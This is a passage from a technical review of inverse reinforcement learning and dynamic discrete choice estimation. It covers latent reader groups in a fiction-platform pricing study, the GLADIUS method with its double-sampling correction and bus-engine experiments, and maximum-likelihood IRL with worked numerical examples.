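Lee and colleagues also allow for several groups of readers, each with its own reward, when the data do not record each reader's group. A single reward can be misleading here even if it fits the average choices. Suppose that half the readers quit with probability 0.4 after every episode and the other half with probability 0.1. After the first episode, 25 per cent quit. By the sixth, most of the first group has left, and only 13 per cent of the remaining readers quit. An analyst who assumed one kind of reader would conclude that the series had become more valuable, with V rising from 1.39 to 2.00, although no reader's opinion had changed.

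The solution is an expectation-maximization loop, a standard way of estimating hidden groups. It alternates between two calculations. Given a policy π_k for each group k, the probability that reader i belongs to group k is proportional to

λ_k × the product over periods t of π_k(a_it|s_it)

where λ_k is the group's share of all readers. Given these probabilities, the analyst trains a separate classifier and policy for each group, weighting each reader's record by the probability that the reader belongs to it. The shares λ_k are then updated to the average probabilities, and the loop repeats until the fit stops improving.

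For example, suppose two groups are equally common, and members of the first pay at each paywall with probability 0.6, while members of the second pay with probability 0.2. A reader who pays at a single observed paywall belongs to the first group with probability 0.75, and one who pays at three out of four belongs to it with probability 0.93. The loop therefore needs fairly long records for each person, and groups that behave differently enough to tell apart.

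econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types* sets up a similar problem with a video feed. Some viewers stay with one category, while others tire of it quickly, switch and leave sooner. A method with a single reward can't serve both groups, and ends up fitting one of them.

The software's main test uses an invented serialized story with two groups of readers, 61 states and three actions. According to econirl, its version assigned 89.5 per cent of records to the correct group. The test also computed new policies from the recovered rewards after three kinds of change, and measured how much value a reader would lose by following them instead of the best policy. In the group with worse results, the largest loss was 0.007 after removing an action, 0.015 after changing a reward and 0.119 after changing the transition probabilities.

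This pattern fits the earlier results on counterfactuals, since errors that amount to shaping affect only the last of these changes. Adversarial training evaluates the reward only through the behaviour it produces, so errors close to shaping are the hardest to remove, even with the right anchors.

We can conclude less from the test about the original study, because the software works from a table of states and supplied transition probabilities, whereas Lee and colleagues apply neural networks to the text of the chapters. Rawat and Rust call this estimator model-free, meaning that it uses the recorded transitions directly. That suits fiction, because it is hard to specify what readers expect of the next episode. Neither the software version nor adversarial training in general produces a likelihood from which to calculate standard errors, so an analyst needs another way to get them, such as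 repeating the estimation on resampled readers.

### What the fiction study found

According to the abstract in Lee's *Selected Abstracts*, two groups of readers account for most of the reading on the platform and nearly all of the purchases. The study calls them "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", after what they tend to do when an episode isn't yet free.

The researchers used the estimated rewards to predict the effects of other pricing policies. Rawat and Rust report that free access can increase later purchases among readers with a high willingness to pay, because free episodes keep them reading through the weaker parts of a series. The study therefore recommends charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, which it predicts would raise revenue while preserving overall use. Changing how long readers wait for free access can also encourage them to pay.

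The pricing predictions should not depend much on whether the reward for quitting is really zero. A price change adds an amount to the reward for reading, and if the analyst knows that amount, the prediction doesn't depend on the anchor. Here the amount comes from readers' estimated response to prices, which a wrong anchor doesn't change as long as the reward for quitting doesn't itself vary with the price. Other problems can still affect the predictions. For example, if the platform already charged more for its best episodes and the network missed part of what made them good, readers would appear less sensitive to price than they are.

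Predictions about waiting times are less reliable. If a longer wait only lowers the reward, the same argument applies. But if it changes when the next episode becomes available, it changes the transition probabilities, and the predictions then depend on the assumption about quitting.

Another paper in *Selected Abstracts*, by Lee, Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir, provides some outside evidence on waiting. It studies a natural experiment in which a US fiction platform shortened its waits across 10,000 series with more than a million users. Shorter waits substantially increased total reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could replace paid reading with free reading, except in series where each episode strongly drives readers to the next. This supports the general prediction that waiting times affect how many people pay, but it doesn't directly test the estimated rewards. A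 direct test would require predicting the effect of a particular change and then comparing the prediction with what readers did.

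## Training on choice likelihood and Bellman error together

Deep PQR estimates the policy first and uses it to estimate Q and the reward, so errors in the first stage carry over into the later ones. Its repeated regressions may also fail to converge. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain cite a result by Nan Jiang and Tengyang Xie that regressions of this kind can diverge even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the true solution. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* presents their own method, GLADIUS (Gradient-based Learning with Ascent-Descent for Inverse Utility learning from Samples), which trains one Q-network on the choices and the anchor's payoff at the same time.

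### Differences from the choices, levels from the anchor

The network takes a state and returns a Q-value for each action, and these values determine V(s) and π(a|s). For each recorded decision, the loss is

−log π(a|s) + 1{a = a₀} × (g(s) + βE[V(s')|s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀))²

Here g(s) is the anchor's known reward, and 1{a = a₀} equals one if the decision-maker took the anchor and zero otherwise.

The first term, the negative log-likelihood, is small when the network gives the recorded actions a high probability. Like the policy, it depends only on differences in Q between actions in the same state. The second term, the squared Bellman error at the anchor action, determines the level of Q in each state. The loss leaves out the Bellman errors of the other actions because they contain the rewards the analyst is trying to find.

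Take the firm that stays out of a market with probability 0.5 when outside and leaves with probability 0.2 when inside. The first term is lowest when "in" has the same Q as "out" for a firm outside, and a Q that is 1.39 higher for a firm inside. That leaves two unknown levels, x = Q(1,out) and y = Q(2,out). With β = 0.9 and a zero reward for "out", which always leads to state 1, the Bellman errors are

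State 1: 0.9(x + 0.69) − x = 0.62 − 0.1x

State 2: 0.9(x + 0.69) − y = 0.62 + 0.9x − y

Both are zero only when x and y equal 6.24, which is also the solution of the anchor equation.

The identification theorem guarantees that one Q meets both conditions, so any Q that minimizes the sum also minimizes each part. This assumes exact probabilities and a sufficiently flexible network. With a smaller network, reducing the Bellman error may worsen the fit to the choices. The result then depends on the weight on each part, and GLADIUS weights them equally.

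When β is close to one, the loss determines the overall level of Q only weakly. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant C to the correct V leaves a Bellman error of only (1 − β)C. With β = 0.95, a network whose Q-values are all too high by 1 has a Bellman error of 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the squared term. The recovered rewards are also wrong by only 0.05. The error in the level of Q matters more for welfare calculations, which use V itself.

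### Squaring the error from a single record

The Bellman error contains the expected value of the next state, but each record shows only the state that followed. V at that state equals the expectation on average, but substituting it makes the squared error too large on average, because variation in V across possible next states adds to it.

Suppose a trader decides each year whether to take a stall at a fair. The fair is busy or quiet with equal probability, whatever the trader did the year before, and the trader knows which it will be before deciding. The trader stays at home with probability 0.2 in busy years and 0.5 in quiet ones. Staying at home is the anchor action, with a reward of zero, and β = 0.9. Because the trader's choice doesn't affect the next state, the log-odds of taking a stall equal its true reward, which is 1.39 in a busy year and 0 in a quiet one.

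The correct V is 11.97 in a busy year and 11.05 in a quiet one. Q for staying at home is 0.9 times their average, or 10.36, in both. Each record of the trader staying at home then gives one of two errors:

Next year busy: 0.9 × 11.97 − 10.36 = 0.41

Next year quiet: 0.9 × 11.05 − 10.36 = −0.41

These average to zero, as they should at the correct Q, but the square of each is 0.17. The average squared error therefore stays at 0.17 however many records the analyst collects. Kang gives the general formula:

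average squared one-record error = (Bellman error)² + β² × variance of V(s')

The variance causes harm because it isn't constant. It depends on V, which comes from the network, so training can lower the loss by moving V in busy years closer to V in quiet years. In this example, the loss is lowest when the gap between them is 0.46 instead of 0.92. The average squared error falls to 0.09, even though the Bellman errors are no longer zero. The estimated rewards of taking a stall become 1.06 and 0.13, and the fit to the trader's choices is still perfect.

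This is known as the double-sampling problem because a second independent draw of the next state would solve it. The analyst could multiply the errors from the two draws instead of squaring one error, and the product would equal the squared Bellman error on average. But historical records with many variables rarely contain two outcomes of the same action in the same state. Deep PQR avoids the problem by holding its targets fixed during each regression, so the regression can't reduce their spread.

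### Correcting the error with a second network

GLADIUS estimates the variance with a second network, ζ(s,a), which predicts V(s') from the current state and action. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of V(s'), and the squared error that remains is the variance. The analyst can therefore subtract β² times ζ's squared error from the original term:

(g(s) + βV(s') − Q(s,a₀))² − β²(V(s') − ζ(s,a₀))²

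For the trader, the best prediction after a year at home is 11.51, which is off by 0.46 in either direction. Subtracting 0.81 × 0.46² = 0.17 makes the corrected error zero at the true Q.

Keeping V(s') in the Bellman error, rather than replacing it with ζ, lets each training step account for how the network's weights affect both Q at the current state and the value of the next state. With ζ, each step would treat the next state's value as given and adjust Q only at the current state.

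Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Take a batch of records and compute V(s') for each from the current Q-network. Adjust ζ slightly so that it predicts these values better. This step uses records of every action.
2. Take another batch and hold ζ fixed. Adjust the Q-network slightly to reduce the negative log-likelihood of all the choices, plus the corrected squared error where the decision-maker took the anchor.
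3. Repeat both steps many times, then compute the reward for each recorded state and action as Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a).

ζ has to be trained on every action because the reward formula in the last step uses the expected next value after each action. The analyst never estimates transition probabilities.

The correction works only if ζ keeps up with the Q-network. If ζ's predictions are out of date, their squared error exceeds the variance, and the corrected term becomes too small or even negative. The next step could then lower the loss just by moving V further from ζ's predictions.

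If an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the variance is zero, so the analyst can drop ζ and compute the reward as Q(s,a) − βV(s'). Text generation works this way, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. Kang and colleagues cite research on language models as an example of deterministic transitions, but they don't apply GLADIUS to text. Recovering a reward for text would require a word whose reward is known in every context, and it is hard to think of one. Even the reward for ending the text depends on context, since stopping makes sense after a complete answer but not halfway through a sentence.

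### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Training a neural network can stall where no small change to the weights helps, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Kang and colleagues prove that this can't happen with GLADIUS under certain conditions. Their proof uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. When a loss satisfies this inequality, its squared slope is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so the loss can be flat only at its minimum.

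Adding two such losses can destroy this property, because their gradients may cancel. Here they can't cancel completely, because the gradient of the likelihood term changes only the differences between action values, while part of the gradient of the Bellman term shifts the values of all actions in a state together.

The typical error in Q is the sum of two parts. The first shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. The second shrinks at best like 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of training steps, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many steps.

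The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true Q exactly. It also has a conditioning requirement that, throughout training, small changes in the weights can move the network's outputs at all the sampled states and actions independently. This is impossible if there are more of these outputs than weights.

Sufficiently wide networks meet the requirement, but the networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers of ten units. In the largest experiment, the network has about 1,150 weights for some 160,000 sampled state-action pairs, so the theorem can't apply. In the smallest, it has about 150 weights for at most 40 pairs. The theorem may apply there, but the analyst could also simply count the choices in each state.

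Widening the networks can bring back the double-sampling problem. If no state occurs twice in the data, a wide enough ζ can fit every record's own V(s') exactly, so its squared error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. In the formulas in the paper's appendix, the Bellman loss likewise becomes the plain average of squared one-record errors when every anchor state is distinct. Using a smaller network or stopping training early can prevent this overfitting, but the guarantee of reaching the lowest loss doesn't cover those cases.

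An analyst also can't use the theorem to work out how much data is enough, because the paper doesn't calculate the constants in its bounds, and some may be enormous. One step of the proof uses a lower limit on the anchor's probability, exp(−2B)/k, where B is the largest absolute Q-value and k is the number of actions. In the bus-engine experiment below, this limit is less than 10⁻⁵⁰, although the manager replaces even the newest engines 9 per cent of the time.

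### Bus engines with a known reward

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus study. An engine's mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping the engine costs an amount equal to its mileage, and the mileage then rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Replacing it costs 5 and returns the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each trajectory follows one bus for 100 periods. The researchers trained each method on 80 per cent of the trajectories and measured the average percentage error of its reward estimates on the decisions in the rest.

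Rust's method used the true transition probabilities and the correct form of the reward, so it had to estimate only two numbers, the cost per unit of mileage and the cost of replacement. ML-IRL, a more recent maximum-likelihood method, used the same information and did about as well. The other methods used neural networks and were not given the transition probabilities.

One of these was SAmQ, which Geng, Nassif and Manzanares introduced in 2023. It uses k-means clustering to group states with similar estimated Q-values, then solves the model for the groups instead of the individual states. This greatly reduces computation, but it treats all states in a group alike. If their rewards differ, this causes an error that more data can't remove.

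The researchers also included IQ-Learn, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues that trains a Q-network directly, and behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded choices without using the Bellman equation.

| Trajectories | Rust's method | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62% | 3.44% | 4.92% | 114% | 81% |
| 250 | 1.37% | 0.84% | 3.65% | 113% | 72% |
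| 1,000 | 0.71% | 0.52% | 1.55% | 113% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 0.40% | 0.12% | – | 119% | 46% |

SAmQ has no result for 5,000 trajectories because its code ran out of memory from 2,500 upwards.

IQ-Learn's error was above 100 per cent, which is worse than estimating every reward as zero. Kang shows that more data doesn't help, because adding any function of the state to Q doesn't change the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits the choices. Only a penalty on large rewards selects a level for each state, and the rewards with the smallest penalty need not be the true ones. Cloning doesn't determine the levels either, so comparing these two methods with one that has an anchor gives only weak evidence of how well they were trained.

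GLADIUS's advantage over Rust's method is more surprising. With up to 1,000 trajectories, its lead is smaller than the standard error reported for Rust's method, but with 5,000 the lead is clear. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data. Most decisions occur at mileages 1 to 5, where the network has plenty of examples, and the error measure gives these mileages the most weight. Rust's method fits a single number, the cost per unit of mileage, so a small error in it affects every mileage.

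This is unlikely to be the main reason. With the correct formula and the true transitions, maximum likelihood is as precise in large samples as any method with the same information can be, but GLADIUS had information that Rust's method lacked.

The paper doesn't say which action was the anchor, but it was almost certainly replacement, with its true reward of −5 supplied in advance. With only 50 trajectories, GLADIUS estimated the reward for replacement to within 0.002 of −5 at every mileage from 1 to 10, while Rust's method estimated it at −4.81. Kang also names replacement as the anchor in this problem.

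Replacements make up more than 40 per cent of the test decisions, so for those GLADIUS was scored on an answer it already had. The appendix lists the estimates from two runs in full, which makes it possible to separate the errors for the two actions:

| | Keeping, 50 trajectories | Replacing, 50 trajectories | Keeping, 1,000 trajectories | Replacing, 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's method | 3.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
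| GLADIUS | 6.2% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |

On the rewards that both had to estimate, GLADIUS was much less accurate than Rust's method with 50 trajectories and more accurate with 1,000. But GLADIUS was given the replacement cost, which makes the other rewards easier to estimate. Raising the replacement and maintenance costs together changes the manager's behaviour relatively little, so the choices determine one cost much more precisely once the other is known. A rough calculation from the model's choice probabilities suggests that knowing the replacement cost would cut the error of Rust's method by about two thirds. Its error would be about 0.24 per cent with 1,000 trajectories, less than half of GLADIUS's, and about 0.13 per cent with 5,000, roughly the same as GLADIUS's.

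The experiment is still a success, since the method had to learn the shape of the running costs and the effects of the transitions from data. But it doesn't test the correction for double sampling. Replacing an engine always returns the mileage to 1, so V(s') has no variance after the anchor action and there is nothing to correct. The second network matters here only for the reward of keeping an engine, where the next mileage is random.

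### Irrelevant variables and rare mileages

In a harder version of the test, Kang and colleagues added variables that take new random values each period and affect neither the rewards nor the mileage. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS had an error of 1.24 per cent with 2 such variables, 6.07 per cent with 20 and 11.35 per cent with 100. SAmQ was close behind with 2 variables, and with 5 its error was 2.77 per cent, against 2.51 for GLADIUS, but the paper reports no SAmQ results for more than 5. If GLADIUS's estimates for replacement were still almost exact with 100 variables, its error for keeping an engine must have been about 20 per cent.

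A hundred variables with 20 values each make about 10¹³⁰ possible states, far too many for Rust's method, which solves the model state by state. The reward still depends on mileage alone, so the experiment shows that GLADIUS can largely ignore irrelevant inputs, but not how well it would learn a reward that depends on many variables. The experiment is also another weak test of the correction, because the true V doesn't vary with the added variables.

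GLADIUS was least reliable at high mileages, where the manager hardly ever keeps an engine. Among about 20,000 test decisions in the larger of the two listed runs, the manager kept an engine once at mileage 8 and never at 9 or 10. Beyond the well-covered mileages, the network's estimated cost of keeping an engine rose almost linearly, by about 1.76 per unit of mileage with 50 trajectories and 0.86 with 1,000, when the true figure is 1. At mileage 10, where the true cost is 10, the estimates were 13.7 and 9.4. Rust's method gave 9.7 and 10.1 because it had the correct formula.

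These mistakes barely affect the reported scores, which weight each mileage by how often it occurs under current behaviour. They would matter more in a counterfactual. If engines became much more expensive, the manager would keep them longer, and the prediction would depend on running costs at the mileages where GLADIUS had the least data.

### Recovering a reward or copying behaviour

Without its Bellman term, the GLADIUS loss is the behavioural cloning loss. Every Q that solves the full problem therefore also solves the cloning problem, but most solutions to the cloning problem have the wrong levels. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering a reward, and that anyone who only wants to reproduce behaviour should use cloning.

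The experiments compared GLADIUS with other methods, including behavioural cloning, on three standard control tasks: landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link pendulum. A trained policy served as the expert and supplied between 1 and 15 demonstrations. All the methods matched the expert on the pole. On the pendulum, cloning outscored GLADIUS at every number of demonstrations, mostly by small margins. On the lander, GLADIUS did better with 1 and 3 demonstrations, while cloning did better with 7, 10 and 15. With 7, cloning reached 106 per cent of the expert's average score and GLADIUS 101 per cent.

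The paper's claim that cloning "consistently outperforms" is therefore too strong, but cloning was generally as good or better. Cloning is also much simpler and needs no anchor.

Rawat and Rust compare imitation with reduced-form econometrics, which summarizes behaviour without estimating preferences. Such models can predict the effects of some policy changes if the policy varied enough in the past. For example, if bus companies had faced many different engine prices, an analyst could include the price in the state and estimate directly how replacement depends on it. The analyst needs a reward when the data contain nothing like the planned change.

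Once the analyst has estimated the reward, they can also predict the response to new payoffs without transition probabilities. Kang and colleagues suggest adding the payoff change to the estimated reward in each record and running a standard offline reinforcement learning method on the result. But GLADIUS avoids estimating transition probabilities only while it recovers the reward, so if the transitions change, for example because engines wear out more slowly, the analyst has to model the new transitions and solve for the best policy under them.

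## Maximum-likelihood offline IRL as structural estimation

GLADIUS fits Q to the recorded choices, then calculates the reward. Rust's older method starts from a reward formula and searches for the parameters that make the choices most likely. Since 2022, Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li, Alfredo Garcia and Mingyi Hong have adapted this approach to neural networks and robot control. Their algorithms use the likelihood from econometrics but omit the anchor, so they do not fix the payoff of any action.

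### Rust's nested search

Rust's 1987 method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, runs one loop inside another. The analyst first estimates the transition probabilities and chooses a reward formula r(s,a;θ) with a few unknown parameters θ. The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick trial values for θ.
2. Solve the equations for Q and V at those values, by applying them repeatedly until Q stops changing, and compute the policy π_θ.
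3. Add up log π_θ(a|s) over all the recorded decisions. The total is the log-likelihood.
4. Adjust θ to raise the log-likelihood and go back to step 2, until no adjustment raises it further.

The firm enters a market with probability 0.5 when outside and stays with probability 0.8 when inside, with β = 0.9. The reward formula has two parameters, a yearly profit and an entry cost, and "out" pays zero. Suppose the data contain 100 decisions from each state, in exactly these proportions. A trial profit of 1 and entry cost of 2 imply an entry probability of 0.60 and a staying probability of 0.92, which give a log-likelihood of −128.5. The search ends at a profit of 0.56 and an entry cost of 1.39, where the log-likelihood is −119.4.

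Step 2 takes little computation in a small problem. Rawat and Rust estimate that one round of updating takes about |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For the simulated bus company, with 20 mileages and two actions, that is 800 operations. At β = 0.95, about 270 rounds reduce the error to a millionth of its original size.

An airline's state might contain ten continuous variables. A grid with ten points for each has 10¹⁰ states, so one round takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations unless most transitions are impossible. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 15 hours to complete the rounds for a single trial value of θ. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof that, in the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables for any algorithm, though problems with finitely many actions may avoid this growth.

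The inner loop also needs the transition probabilities, and any error in them affects every solution. Su and Judd removed the nesting in 2012 by searching over θ and V together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. Kang points out that their method still needs the transition probabilities, and it has a constraint for every state.

### A gradient made of discounted counts

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, keep Rust's two levels. Their method, ML-IRL, maximizes the discounted log-likelihood

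L(θ) = E_data[Σₜ βᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π_θ is the best policy for the reward r(s,a;θ), including the entropy term. Optimization researchers call this a bilevel problem, because evaluating the outer objective requires the solution of an inner one.

The softmax rule and the Bellman equation together give

log π_θ(a|s) = r(s,a;θ) + βE[V_θ(s')|s,a] − V_θ(s)

When we add these terms along a path, the discounted value of each next state cancels, on average, against the same value one period later. Only the value of the first state is left:

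L(θ) = E_data[Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)]

A small change in θ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on V, because the policy was already optimal. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = E_data[Σₜ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)] − E_model[Σₜ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ)]

The first expectation follows the recorded behaviour and the second follows π_θ. For the firm, both come down to discounted counts of what it does, starting from outside the market:

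| | Recorded behaviour | Model with profit 1 and entry cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of operating | 6.85 | 8.43 |
| Entries | 1.92 | 1.46 |

The model firm operates too often, so the gradient lowers the profit. It also enters too rarely, so the gradient lowers the entry cost. Both move towards the values that fit best, 0.56 for the profit and 1.39 for the entry cost.

### One policy step for each reward step

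Computing the exact gradient would still mean solving the decision problem for every θ. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by improving the policy once per reward update:

1. Compute the Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Form a new policy, with action probabilities proportional to exp Q.
3. Draw one recorded trajectory and simulate another with the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move θ by a small multiple of the difference.

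This works because the policy adjusts much faster than the reward. Suppose the firm's profit is 1 and its entry cost is 2, and the algorithm starts from a policy that chooses each action half the time. After one improvement, the firm enters with probability 0.48 and stays with probability 0.87. After two, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.92, close to the exact solution of 0.60 and 0.92. If θ changes only slightly between improvements, the policy stays close to the exact solution for the current θ.

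Zeng and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, provided the step size shrinks at the same rate. Halving this average therefore takes four times as many updates. This was the first such guarantee for rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. However, the gradient can also be small away from the maximum likelihood, so the guarantee does not ensure that the search finds it.

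Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024) give a longer treatment in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, which first circulated in 2022 and became a journal article. They note that one constant that the rate depends on grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the large problems that motivated the method, and they rely on experiments to show that it works there.

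Their experiments also use a different policy step. Q can't be computed exactly for a complicated robot, so the program runs several steps of soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) objects that this implementation has no convergence guarantee. The objection is largely right, because the journal article allows an approximate Q only if its error is small at every state and action, and nobody can check that for a neural network.

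### Linear rewards and maximum entropy

The guarantees are stronger when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a;θ) = θ·φ(s,a). The firm's reward has this form, with operating and entering as the features. For such a reward, the gradient is zero when the model's discounted feature totals match those in the record.

Maximum-entropy IRL imposes the same matching condition and chooses the policy with the highest entropy among those that satisfy it. In the 2022 paper, Zeng and colleagues prove that this problem is the dual of maximum-likelihood IRL. The reward weights in the maximum-likelihood problem are the multipliers on the matching constraints in the maximum-entropy problem, and at the optimum the log-likelihood equals minus the entropy. Their proof covers the version of maximum-entropy IRL that accounts for uncertain transitions, and they describe the earlier argument for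 the equivalence as heuristic.

Duality makes the objective concave in θ, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks in general. In the journal article, Zeng and colleagues suggest that very wide networks might behave similarly because they are almost linear in their weights, and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* studies that case.

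The concave objective differs slightly from Rust's likelihood. Given a finite record, Zeng and colleagues maximize the recorded rewards minus the expected V of the first state. This equals the log-likelihood on average, but in a finite record it also reflects chance variation in the transitions. They argue that their objective is more accurate because a small record may represent the transitions poorly.

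The trader example from the previous section suggests otherwise. The trader takes a stall with probability 0.8 in busy years and 0.5 in quiet ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Suppose that, with each year weighted by its discount, busy years by chance make up 60 per cent of one record, which is less than one standard deviation from the expected 50 per cent. Busy years in which the trader takes a stall then make up 48 per cent of the total weight. A model in which half of all years are busy can match this only if the trader takes a stall in 96 per cent of busy years. The estimated rewards for taking a stall are then 3.18 in busy years and −0.41 in quiet ones, while the true rewards are 1.39 and 0.

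Rust's likelihood avoids this error because it depends only on what the trader chose in each kind of year. With many traders the luck averages out, but the matching objective is still noisier than the likelihood. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms that the two objectives coincide in a finite sample when transitions are deterministic, and otherwise only in the limit of infinite data.

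For linear rewards between 0 and 1, the journal article also calculates that about 740 trajectories are enough, with 95 per cent confidence, for the estimated policy to have an average KL divergence of 0.1 from the true one. (KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) The proof uses a bound that holds for a reward chosen before seeing the data, but applies it to a reward chosen using that data, so more trajectories may be needed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a newer bound in which halving the divergence takes about twice as many trajectories, instead of four times as many.

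### The payoffs that the likelihood leaves free

The likelihood depends on the reward only through the policy, so every shaped version of a reward has the same likelihood. The firm's two-parameter formula hides this by setting the reward for "out" to zero. If we add a third parameter for a payment on leaving, the estimates depend on where the search starts.

For any firm that starts outside the market, whatever its policy, the discounted counts satisfy

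0.1 × years of operating − entries + exits = 0

In the record, for example, 0.685 − 1.918 + 1.233 = 0. The gradient is the difference between recorded and model counts, so it never moves the parameters in the direction that raises the profit by 0.1 and both the entry cost and the exit payment by 1. This is the same shaping change that turned an entry cost of 2 into 3 in the first section. Whatever the starting values contain in that direction is still there at the end:

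| Starting values (profit, entry cost, exit payment) | Final profit | Final entry cost | Final exit payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 | 0.67 | −0.72 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.54 | 1.17 | −0.22 |
| Exit payment held at 0 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0 |

All three sets of estimates come from plain gradient steps and fit the choices perfectly. With a neural network, the estimates also depend on the architecture and the optimizer, which are unrelated to what the firm is paid on leaving.

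Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the journal article. They prove that the best-fitting linear reward is unique if the analyst knows the true reward of a reference action in every state, which is equivalent to the anchor assumption. Without it, they write, the policy still converges to the expert's, but the reward parameters may not converge to their true values. Uniqueness also requires that no two features be identical, because the choices would then determine only the sum of their weights.

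The reference action appears in these proofs but not in the algorithm. When there are finitely many actions, an analyst could easily add it by having the program return the known payoff for that action and use the network for the others. In robotics, however, there is rarely an action whose payoff is known in every state.

The newer *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* doesn't fill the gap either. It bounds the squared error in the reward parameters, but only in the Hessian norm, which weights each error by the objective's curvature in its direction. The objective is flat in the direction of shaping, so errors there have zero weight.

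### Learning the transitions from data

The 2022 algorithm has to simulate new trajectories, which requires a simulator or known transition probabilities. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement. It uses two datasets, a small one of expert demonstrations and a much larger one of transitions that may come from less skilled behaviour.

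The method first trains several neural networks on the transitions, each predicting a normal distribution over the next state. Together they form the world model, which replaces the simulator. The model may be badly wrong where data are scarce, and a policy trained inside it could exploit those errors. The inner problem therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, for example one proportional to the largest spread any network predicts.

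Training then alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward, as before. The program uses MOPO, an existing offline reinforcement learning method, to improve the policy over 20 simulated episodes. It then compares an expert trajectory with a simulated one and updates the reward network.

The main theorem gives the number of transitions needed for the chosen reward to come within ε of the highest attainable likelihood. For finitely many states, it is proportional to

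m × n × (βC / ((1 − β)ε))² × log(m/δ)

Here m is the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, n is the number of states it visits, C bounds the size of V, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by about 120, not counting the rise in C.

Zeng and colleagues stress that the transition data need to cover only what the expert does. This helps less than it seems, because an expert who follows the softmax rule takes every action with some probability in every state it reaches. The theorem therefore requires many transitions for every action in those states, including actions the expert almost never takes.

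This theorem holds for nonlinear rewards, but it assumes that the analyst has found the best-fitting reward. The algorithm is proven to find that reward only when rewards are linear. For neural networks, the guarantee is again that the gradient becomes small. According to Kang's lecture note, the paper bounds the squared error of the reward, but the paper's main theorems bound the likelihood, and therefore how closely the policy matches the expert's.

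The penalty can also distort the estimated reward. Suppose the world model's predictions are uncertain when the example firm stays in the market, so the penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying. The real firm knows its market and faces no such penalty. To reproduce the firm's choices, the estimator must raise the reward for staying from 0.56 to 1.06, assuming that "out" has zero reward and the model is otherwise accurate. An analyst who used this reward without the penalty would predict that the firm stays with probability 0.92 instead of 0.80, and enters with probability 0.63 instead of 0.50. The distortion is small where transition data are plentiful, so good coverage of the expert's behaviour reduces it.

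Kang calls the method a neural version of Hotz and Miller's approach with an added penalty, because both require estimated transitions. Its structure is closer to that of Rust's approach, since it proposes a reward, computes the resulting behaviour and compares that with the observed behaviour. Hotz and Miller start from estimated choice probabilities, which this method does not need. Kang is right that estimating transitions in many dimensions remains difficult and that one could add such a penalty to other methods.

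*BiCQL-ML* (2025) keeps the outer likelihood but uses conservative Q-learning for the inner problem. This method learns Q from recorded transitions and keeps its values low for actions the data don't support. The paper proves that the procedure converges to a single reward and Q-function, under assumptions that make each round of updates a contraction. If the reward network can represent shaped versions of a reward, this uniqueness must come from the assumptions and is not evidence that the procedure finds the true reward.

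### How well the policies performed

Most of the experiments measure how well a robot performs after training. In the 2022 paper and the journal article, Zeng and colleagues used five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave each method either one expert trajectory or five. They tested ML-IRL with a reward that depends only on the state and with one that also depends on the action.

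The closest competing method was f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. The scores are total rewards under the simulator's own reward function, averaged over six training runs in the one-trajectory setting and five in the five-trajectory setting.

| Robot | f-IRL, one trajectory | ML-IRL state-only, one | ML-IRL state-action, one | f-IRL, five trajectories | ML-IRL state-only, five | ML-IRL state-action, five |
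|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,116 | 3,131 | 3,290 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 4,752 | 4,661 | 4,846 |
| Walker | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 4,562 | 4,368 | 4,703 |
| Ant | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,124 | 4,832 | 5,157 |
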